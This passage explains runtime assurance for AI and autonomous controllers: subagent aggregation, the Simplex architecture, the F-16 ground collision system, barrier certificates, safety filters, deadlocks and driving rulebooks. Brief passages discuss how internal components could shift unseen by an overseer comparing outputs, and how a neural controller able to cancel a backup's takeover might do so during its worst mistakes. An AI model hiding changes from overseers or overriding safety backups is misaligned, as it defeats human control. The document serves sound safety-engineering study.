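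Commenters defended the weighted sum. They argued that maximizing it leads to sharing if each extra cake is worth less to a person than the last, and that if one person's cakes are cheaper to make, both people may accept an arrangement that favours whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply. Ngo replied that this gives each side an incentive to exaggerate its costs, and to abandon the deal once it learns that it has lost. The proposal is still a sketch, and there is no proof that bargaining subagents would settle on such procedures.

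*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a more precise account of when parts benefit from joining a whole. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, on the view that an agent predicts what it wants to bring about. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, which matches how language models are trained. The parts are combined by raising each part's probability for an outcome to the power of that part's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

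Suppose two parts with equal weights agree on a favourite outcome but disagree about the rest:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Part B | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Combined by multiplying | 90.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Combined by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Parts A and B each have an expected utility of −0.386 on their own. Multiplying their probabilities raises this to −0.381 for each part, and averaging them lowers it to −0.403. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never benefit one part without harming another, and that two parts with different probabilities can't both gain from multiplying if there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, both can gain, though some sets of parts are incompatible whatever their weights.

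A part can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subparts loses. Lee and colleagues also show that if training gives more weight to a friendly persona in a language model but leaves the model's overall output almost unchanged, either other friendly components must lose weight or an opposing one must gain it. An overseer who compared only the outputs would see very little of this. The result is theoretical, and Lee and colleagues stress that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network. They also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into subagents in many different ways, so a successful split is not evidence that the network contains those parts.

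Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid this problem by looking only at behaviour. They count a group as one agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They also require its behaviour to change in at least some circumstances, because otherwise a rock would count as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

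One example is actor-critic learning, a common training method with two parts. The critic learns to predict rewards accurately, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the goal of maximizing the real reward, but under suitable conditions the pair behaves as if it had that goal. An overseer can then use that goal to predict the pair's behaviour.

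## The F-16's ground collision system: a trusted backup that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, a single module runs the agent unless a trusted backup has to take over, so there is no need to weigh the modules' preferences against each other, as a committee must. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that works in much the same way since 2014. It takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

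### How Simplex divides the work

Sha and colleagues proposed Simplex in 1994 for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means monitoring an unverified controller during operation and overriding it before it breaks a safety property. The design has three parts:

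- The *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The *baseline controller* is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The *decision module* checks the system's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands to carry out.

The baseline controller can help only if it takes over in time. Its *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. The car in the earlier example, two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, is outside this region. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough. Physical systems have inertia, so by the time the decision module finds that the next state is unsafe, it may be too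 late to act.

At every check, the decision module calculates whether anything the advanced controller might do could take the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. If so, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while it can still keep the system inside the region. Otherwise, the advanced controller keeps control, because the system will still be recoverable at the next check.

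This argument requires proof that the baseline controller works, that the engineers have drawn the region correctly, and that the decision module applies the rule. It also requires a limit on what the machine can physically do between checks, such as the engine's maximum acceleration. It requires no proof about the advanced controller, which could be a neural network, contain a bug or be under a hacker's control.

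### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 m/s. The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At this speed, the recoverable region begins 40 metres from the wall.

The decision module has to act sooner than that, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the most the engine can manage, until the next check. The vehicle then covers 2.01 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s, and needs another 40.8 metres to stop. Control must pass to the baseline controller at about 42.8 metres. In general, the switching distance is

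d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

where *v* is the speed, τ the time between checks, *a* the greatest possible acceleration and *b* the braking rate.

The result depends on the sensors, the model of the vehicle and the timing of the checks. Changing one assumption at a time gives these distances:

| Situation | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 42.8 m |
| True speed is 21 m/s but the sensor reads 20 | 47.1 m |
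| Brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| Checks happen every 0.5 s | 54.4 m |

If the engineers set the switch at 42.8 metres and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle can hit the wall at about 9 m/s, even though every component followed its rule. To allow for all three problems at once, the engineers have to set the switch at about 71 metres. This makes the vehicle safer, but the baseline controller often takes over when the advanced controller would have avoided the wall.

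### The same idea in a fighter aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). They happen when pilots are disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target, or lose consciousness from the forces in a tight turn. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin adding it to two of its own jet types.

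FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to build open-source versions, divides the design into a monitor and a controller. They work as follows:

1. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance.
2. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard terrain database.
3. If the path leads into the ground, the controller rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.
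4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

The monitor acts as the decision module, and the roll and pull-up act as the baseline controller. The recoverable region contains every state from which that manoeuvre still clears the terrain. A jet diving at 45 degrees at a steady 200 metres per second loses 141 metres of height for each second it takes to roll upright, and about 290 metres more in the pull-up. If the roll takes one second, the recovery has to begin at least 430 metres above the ground. In a vertical dive at the same speed, the pull-up alone takes about 910 metres.

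A single manoeuvre is enough for fighters because they have powerful engines and climb well. Transport and civilian aircraft climb less steeply but can usually turn more tightly, so their versions of the system choose between at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor in these versions has to predict both which manoeuvres would clear the terrain and when to start.

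The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from testing and service, whereas the ideal Simplex design relies on a proof. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, without a failure. Even if those tests were a fair sample of real emergencies, this strong record could only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 560 recovery attempts, with 95 percent confidence.

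Shapiro also describes a rescue in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, was in another aircraft and could only call "recover" over the radio. The student's jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the software had flown the recovery until they watched the cockpit recording after the mission.

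Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes what may be the same rescue and adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. If so, the software began the recovery and the pilot strengthened it, which nobody outside the cockpit could have seen.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or otherwise put them in danger.
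2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground, dogfight and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. *Prevent collisions.* The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

The ranking means the system does nothing unless it has good evidence that a recovery is necessary and will help. For example, according to the FAA VAIL Project, the system switches itself off if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors. A pull-up based on wrong readings could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

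Unnecessary recoveries are also dangerous, because they can distract or disorient the pilot. If they happen often, pilots turn the system off. Serious emergencies are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor could cause many false alarms for each real emergency. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would end in a ground collision, and the monitor wrongly predicts a collision on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience 100 needless recoveries for every useful one. If the system waits until the last moment to take over, there are fewer needless recoveries, because the pilot has as long as possible to change course.

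The three requirements determine when the system takes control. Once it does, its pull-up commands replace the pilot's ordinary commands. Lockheed Martin says the pilot also has an override, so a conscious pilot can still overrule the software.

### If a neural network were flying

Engineers could put a neural network in the pilot's place and keep much of this design. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path without diagnosing what is wrong with the pilot, so it would not need to diagnose a network's faults either. False alarms would still matter, because operators can switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting a useful network.

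An AI agent's version of the system would have to omit the pilot's override, because a network that could cancel the takeover might do so when it was making its worst mistakes. The safety argument would then depend on the network again.

Switching off when in doubt is also much harder to justify when a network is in control. When Auto GCAS can't trust its sensors, it leaves control with a trained pilot, who is usually competent and may be able to see the ground. With a network, switching off leaves control with the one component nobody has verified. The Simplex argument therefore requires the baseline controller to take over while it still can if the decision module can't establish that waiting is safe. But the baseline controller may need the same sensors, in which case neither waiting nor taking over is safe.

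A network that keeps learning may also change its behaviour in response to takeovers, and a later design called Neural Simplex uses this.

### Saves and failures

The newest dated count, from December 2, 2026, is the manufacturer's. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's figure as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

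In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 pilots and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It has already saved more than 10 pilots. Counting saves requires some judgement about what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground. The FAA VAIL Project also reports that in more than eight years after installation, F-16s with the system had no accidents of the kind it is meant to prevent.

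A backup can also fail along with the equipment it depends on. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea had a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes how the aircraft lost its main navigation system, horizon display, communications and Auto GCAS in less than 30 seconds. No warning messages appeared. The pilot was in thick cloud and found that the standby horizon display was wrong too. After leaving the cloud, the pilot judged the aircraft too low and steep to recover and ejected safely at 710 feet.

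This crash is consistent with the accident record, since the aircraft was already faulty. But an automatic recovery could have helped, and the fault that disoriented the pilot had also disabled the recovery system. Air Education and Training Command's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes another crash in which the main flight and navigation instruments failed in cloud. Engineers can reduce the risk of one fault disabling both the pilot's instruments and the backup by giving the backup its own power and sensors, though that adds weight and cost.

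There is less public evidence about unwanted activations. When the system had saved four pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still checking fixes for issues found in the field, but did not specify the issues. The number of saves doesn't show how well the system meets its second requirement, because it excludes unneeded recoveries.

### When two safety functions disagree

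Mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, which has developed an integrated system called Auto ICAS to prevent both mid-air and ground collisions. Aircraft with the system exchange their location, speed and altitude by radio so that they can steer around each other, again at the last possible moment. AFRL successfully flight-tested it in 2017, but the radio link used in the tests was unsuitable for service, and AFRL still lacked a fast, encrypted replacement when it described the project several years later.

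The two functions can require opposite manoeuvres. If a jet is diving towards a hillside and another aircraft is passing just above, pulling up avoids the hill but may cause a mid-air collision. In their descriptions of Auto ICAS, neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin specifies which threat takes priority in such a case.

A fixed ranking would not make the aircraft safe, even though it would settle whose command the aircraft obeys. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example is 45 metres from the wall, and a lorry 3 metres behind it is also travelling at 20 m/s and needs 50 metres to stop. The vehicle could brake to avoid the wall or drive on to avoid the lorry, but no choice of speed avoids both, because the lorry can't stop until 2 metres past the wall. The vehicle is in the recoverable region for each danger separately but not for the two together.

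Verifying two backups separately therefore doesn't verify the system that combines them. Engineers need to find the states from which a single plan avoids both dangers, and design the system to switch to that plan before it leaves those states. It helps to have more manoeuvres available. For instance, if a straight climb would hit the other aircraft, a climbing turn might clear both it and the hill.

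*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, presents a formal model of Simplex for drones. The model so far covers one monitor and one backup. The researchers leave a second backup, and systems made of several Simplex structures, for future work. Such structures run at the same time, so the model has to represent how they interact. If engineers ranked the monitors, they would also need to prove that a higher-ranked backup can interrupt a lower-ranked one halfway through without leaving the aircraft in a state that neither can handle.

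### Checking the backup plan in flight

Verifying even one baseline controller can be difficult. Mehmood and colleagues note that there is no direct method for constructing a trusted baseline controller and decision module when the system's equations are nonlinear, as an aircraft's are. Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, accepts an unverified baseline controller and checks each of its plans before use. At every step:

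1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller produces a plan that starts with that command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system would stay safe throughout, and forever afterwards if it kept repeating the last command, the plan replaces the one in storage. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

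Suppose the vehicle is 43 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the advanced controller proposes accelerating. The plan "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stopped" passes the check, so the vehicle accelerates. At the next check, the advanced controller proposes accelerating again, but this time the vehicle would hit the wall, so the decision module rejects the plan. The stored plan now starts with braking, and the vehicle stops about 20 centimetres from the wall.

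Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe ones. This holds because every stored plan is either the original safe plan, the rest of a safe plan already under way, or a new plan that passed the check.

A decision module could satisfy this theorem by rejecting everything, but then the vehicle would never move. The researchers therefore prove a second theorem about *transparency*, which is close to Auto GCAS's "do not interfere". The advanced controller stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a safe way out, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module always accepts such plans.

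Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that started on a large circle and flew towards its centre. The baseline controller used neural networks that other researchers had trained to imitate a collision avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex kept the closest pair 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

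Black-Box Simplex still depends on an accurate model of the system and on sensors that are either accurate or have errors within known limits. If the sensors have such errors, the decision module has to check every state the system might reach, which took about two milliseconds in a test with seven simple simulated robots. The F-16 checks used a single predicted path for each aircraft, so they did not test how well the design works with bad sensor readings or wind.

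The system stays safe when computation is slow, because the decision module abandons any check that takes too long and uses the stored plan. But this takes control away from the advanced controller, perhaps often. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers in the experiment chose a new course every two seconds. A real system of that size would need faster or parallel computing.

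The design also obscures why a takeover happened. The decision module may reject a plan because the advanced controller proposed something dangerous, the baseline controller found no escape, or time ran out. An overseer would see the same switch to the stored plan in all three cases, unless the log also included the rejected plans and the check results.

### Proving the switching rule

Other researchers keep the verified baseline controller and make it easier to prove when it should take over. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses a *barrier certificate*, a formula that separates recoverable states from unsafe ones and that the baseline controller can never push across the boundary. For the vehicle and the wall, a suitable formula is

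B = v²/10 − d

which is the distance the vehicle needs minus the distance it has. While the vehicle brakes, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. If B is below zero when braking starts, the vehicle can't reach the wall.

The method derives the switching rule from how fast B could rise under the advanced controller. It estimates this with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a quantity's next value from its current rate of change and how that rate is changing. At 20 m/s with full acceleration, B rises by 2.8 metres in 0.1 seconds, plus a correction of 0.014 metres. Adding this to the 40 metres needed for braking gives a switching distance of 42.8 metres again. The computer evaluates only a short formula at each check, which takes much less computation than simulating a whole plan.

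The researchers tested the method on simulated local power grids run by neural networks. It kept the grids safe even when an attacker interfered with the network, and on average it took over only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The method can use an inexact model of the system, but it needs a correct limit on the model's error. If the real error is larger, the method may take over too late.

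Slagel and colleagues use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their main rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three things that engineers must prove:

- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can already handle the state.
- While the advanced controller runs between checks, the system stays safe, and it is in a state that the backup can handle whenever the monitor's condition fails.
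- From any such state, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. If the follower can fly at most 10 m/s faster than the leader and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to lose the extra speed. A delay of 0.1 seconds between checks adds another metre. While working on the proof, the team discovered that the delay also needs an upper limit, which would be two seconds with these numbers. (The formula printed in the paper gives a smaller distance when checks are less frequent, which is probably a slip. Engineers would do better to work from the machine-checked version, which NASA has published.)

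In another example, a backup controller keeps a fixed-wing drone inside a circular airspace. An unverified controller flies the drone within an inner circle, and the backup turns it towards the centre if it crosses into the surrounding ring. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover before the next check plus twice its turning radius. For a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s, a check every second and a turning radius of up to 100 metres, the minimum width is 220 metres. The proof assumes that the drone's position readings are correct, that it never exceeds its speed limit and that it turns at the expected rate. A strong tailwind could break both of the last two assumptions.

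### Running it beside a neural network

All these proofs assume that the decision module keeps running. If it shares a computer with a large neural network, the network's software could crash the machine, delay the checks or give an attacker a way in. Nesti and colleagues address this by splitting one computer into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one part, where it can only receive readings and send back suggested commands. The other part contains the baseline controller and the monitor, and it alone has access to the sensors and motors.

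They tested this on a system that balances a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an instability index. At 0 the pendulum is perfectly balanced, and at 1 it reaches the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The baseline controller takes over at 1 and gives control back at 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one test, somebody pushed the pendulum and the monitor switched to the baseline controller.

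The experiment's monitor checks whether the pendulum is in the region now, but not whether it will still be there at the next check. In the wall example, that would mean switching at 40 metres instead of 42.8. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting this. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the estimated region was much smaller than the real one, and they report that this never caused a problem in extensive tests.

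They also ran simulations from points on the edge of the region, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5 percent, and the baseline controller did not fail in any of them. They note that these tests can't rule out failure from an untested point.

Timing was also tight, because the system needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving a margin of 24 microseconds. A late reply isn't necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also checks that new commands are arriving and can switch to the backup if they stop.

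The team's second test machine was a rover that drives down a corridor and avoids obstacles using a camera and a laser scanner. The equations for a pendulum are well known, but it is difficult to write equations that cover everything a rover might encounter, so the researchers replaced the calculated region with a "safety envelope", which can limit the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles. Engineers can apply such limits to far more complicated machines, but without a calculation showing that the baseline controller can recover from every state within those limits.

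## Safety filters in flight: constraints that correct another module's command

A safety filter leaves the main module in control and changes its command only as far as the constraints require, whereas a Simplex decision module switches control of the whole machine to a backup when danger is near.

### The nearest permitted command

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function, h, turns the system's state into a single number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands for which

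dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. At every step, the filter finds the permitted command *u* closest to the one the main module wants:

minimize |u − u_wanted|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a robot on a straight track must stay below the 10-metre mark, so h is 10 minus its position. At 8 metres, h is 2. Driving forward at *u* metres per second lowers h at the same rate, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. If α is 1, the limit is 2 m/s. If the main module commands 5 m/s, the filter outputs 2. If it commands 1 m/s, or any reverse speed, the filter changes nothing. At 9 metres the limit is 1 m/s and at 9.9 metres it is 0.1, so the robot gets ever closer to the mark without reaching it.

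A higher rate makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α at 3, the limit at 8 metres is 6 m/s, so the request for 5 m/s passes unchanged. The filter starts to intervene at 1.67 metres from the mark, and the robot must then brake at 15 m/s², which is more than most brakes can manage. With α at 1, the filter intervenes at 5 metres from the mark, and the robot needs to brake at only 5 m/s².

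This example assumes that the command sets the robot's speed directly. If the command sets acceleration instead, it has no immediate effect on the distance to the mark, and the condition can't restrict it. Hobbs and colleagues point to high-order barrier functions for such cases. Designers can also include speed in h, as in the barrier certificate for the vehicle and the wall.

### Guardrails on a fighter jet

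In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). As far as they know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They completed 14 tests in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. An AI system can fly the VISTA, but a human pilot flew it in all these tests, with instructions to try to break the filter's limits.

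Guardrails enforced three kinds of limit: on the g-force, on altitude, and on horizontal position, where a "geofence" marked off forbidden airspace. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The filter works as follows:

1. It simulates the turn from the aircraft's current state.
2. It sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, counting all the altitude and geofence limits and whether the aircraft completes the turn.
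3. It converts h into a weight, λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant. The weight is 1 when h is zero and close to 0 when h is large.
4. It sends the aircraft a blend of the two commands: (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

For the g-force, Guardrails simply cuts off any command outside the permitted range.

This differs from the textbook filter in two ways. Guardrails doesn't search for the nearest permitted command, and it doesn't need to calculate how h changes with each part of the aircraft's state. That calculation becomes very demanding for a system as complex as an aircraft when h comes from a simulated manoeuvre. The price is that the correction is no longer minimal. The weight depends on the aircraft's state and not on what the pilot asks for, so near a limit the blend also alters commands that were already safe. The robot at 8 metres illustrates the difference, with β at 1 and "stop" as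 the backup:

| Wanted speed | Textbook filter | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| −1 m/s (reverse) | −1 m/s | −0.86 m/s |

Averaging two commands can be dangerous, as with the robot and the bollard. Guardrails avoids this by giving the backup all the weight at the edge of the safe set, where the backup alone is enough to keep the aircraft inside. Singletary and colleagues prove this for their model of the aircraft.

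In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly. In the geofence test, the filter banked the jet until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the jet kept its course. Later tests combined all three kinds of limit, and in one of these tests the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

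Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, though the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter kept the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 g, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model. The jet also bounced gently while the pilot pushed against the floor, because λ kept rising and falling. A more forceful blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. The filter became active well before the aircraft reached the floor, which made it more restrictive than necessary.

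The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. The fourteen successes are encouraging because the pilot was trying to cause failures, but at 95 percent confidence they can't rule out a failure rate as high as 19 percent. They also don't show how the filter would work with an AI pilot, which might issue commands that no human would think of.

### A safe robot that never arrives

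A filter can satisfy every constraint and still keep the main module from reaching its objective. Suppose a robot's goal is 4.5 metres straight ahead, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres is directly in the way. The main module commands 4.5 m/s towards the goal. The robot is at the edge of the safe set, so the filter removes all motion towards the obstacle. The command has no sideways component, so the robot stops. At the next step, the module issues the same command and the filter makes the same correction.

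A small bump may free the robot. If the bump moves it 0.1 metres to one side, the module steers it back towards the centre line at 0.1 m/s. But the obstacle's surface now slopes away, and the filter deflects part of the forward command outwards, at about 0.3 m/s. The outward motion is faster, so the robot slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal.

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved that a robot can also get stuck in a way that bumps don't fix. Their example has the same obstacle, but the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly. After the bump, the controller steers the robot back at 0.6 m/s against an outward deflection of 0.3 m/s, so the robot returns to the point where it stopped. In their simulation, even a robot that started well off to one side got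 stuck there. Their controller combines the safety constraint with a softer demand for progress towards the goal, but the arithmetic is the same for a plain filter.

For plain filters, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that these unwanted stopping points can lie only on the edge of the safe set. It also proves that they stay in the same place whatever h and α the designer uses to describe that set, so adjusting the rate can't remove them. For a robot moving in a plane with one obstacle of limited size, the paper proves, under mild conditions, that the number of stopping points is odd, so there is always at least one. If there is exactly one, a bump frees the robot, but if there are three, one of them draws the robot back after a bump.

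Most remedies steer the robot sideways. Reis and colleagues rotate the controller's objective near an obstacle so that the pull towards the goal never points straight into the obstacle. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2025) adds a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface. The paper proves that one version removes the stopping points even for hollow shapes, where a robot can otherwise get trapped, and reports tests on real robots. The proof treats the robot as a point, so it does not cover tight passages where the robot's exact shape matters.

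Another option is to detect the conflict and temporarily change the goal. For teams of robots, *FORMULA* (2026) declares a deadlock when a robot's safety penalties dominate while its speed stays low. It then shifts the robot's target position until the conflict eases. Brooks's robot Allen used a cruder version of this remedy. Designers can also decide in advance how much each robot should give way when robots block one another. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) derives conditions on these choices that rule out deadlock.

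### When no command is permitted

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a car is driving between a van and a lorry and must keep at least 5 metres from both. The van is 7 metres ahead, travelling at 10 m/s, and the lorry is 6 metres behind, travelling at 14 m/s. For simplicity, assume the car can change to any speed *u* instantly and α is 1.

- The front gap has 2 metres to spare, so it may shrink at up to 2 m/s. The car must drive at 12 m/s or less.
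- The rear gap has 1 metre to spare, so it may shrink at up to 1 m/s. The car must drive at 13 m/s or more.

Neither gap is too small yet, but no speed satisfies both conditions. The filter's optimization has no solution, so the filter outputs nothing unless its designers have planned for this case.

Limited brakes can cause the same problem with only one constraint. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes a car on cruise control that gets so close to the vehicle in front that it would have to brake harder than it can. A preset fallback command may not help. In a simulation from *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), the program used a fixed braking rate of 2 m/s² when the optimization failed, and the car then violated its safety constraint.

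It is better to find such conflicts in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify when a filter will always have a permitted command, though only for systems with linear equations. In the example, the car would need to drop back or change lanes before both gaps became this small, and it has little control over a lorry that keeps approaching.

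The usual alternative is to make some constraints *soft*. The filter may break a soft constraint but pays a penalty that grows with the violation. Ignoring the car's own preferred speed, the choice of penalty gives these results:

| How the filter settles the conflict | Car's speed |
|---|---|
| Front gap strictly first | 12 m/s |
| Rear gap strictly first | 13 m/s |
| Squared penalties, front weighted 9 to 1 | 12.1 m/s |
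| Squared penalties, front weighted 99 to 1 | 12.01 m/s |
| Plain penalties, front weighted 2 to 1 | 12 m/s |

With squared penalties, the car always breaks the front constraint a little, because the penalty for a tiny violation is almost zero. With penalties proportional to the violation, any front weight above the rear weight gives the same result as a strict ranking. But even a strict ranking can't protect the rear gap, which at 12 m/s or less falls below 5 metres within half a second unless the lorry slows down.

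*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) compares two ways of ranking constraints on a four-legged robot. The robot's planned route crossed an area with heavy boxes, which the first constraint required it to avoid, and a less dangerous area with a light box in the middle, which the second constraint covered. With a filter that treated the second constraint as soft, the robot hit the light box and continued to the goal. Another filter calculated a command that would satisfy the second constraint alone, then came as close to that command's effect as the first constraint allowed. With this filter, the robot avoided both kinds of box but strayed further from its planned route. In simulations, very large weights on the second constraint made it hard for the robot to return to the route.

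### Rulebooks for automated cars

A self-driving car has far more than two constraints, and they come from safety, traffic law, comfort and local custom. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the car company nuTonomy organized them. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score, such as the time spent above the speed limit. A *rulebook* ranks the rules. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less.

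When the rules form a single ranked list, this ordering is *lexicographic*, like alphabetical order. The car compares outcomes on the top rule and uses the next one only to break a tie, so no amount of comfort can make up for a slightly worse collision. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked against each other, leaving the choice to the car's developers.

Even when every outcome breaks some rule, a car following a rulebook can still pick the least bad one. In one simulated test, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. Braking at its limit of 3.5 m/s², it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook treated collisions that were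 the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

Under the second ranking, the planner accepted a harder impact to avoid blame. Many people would object to this ranking, although the planner followed it correctly. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations should settle the most important priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. Their rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of a place like Massachusetts would take about 200. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from a hand-written ranking and swaps pairs of rule groups whenever this brings the rulebook closer to human judgements of which driving is better.

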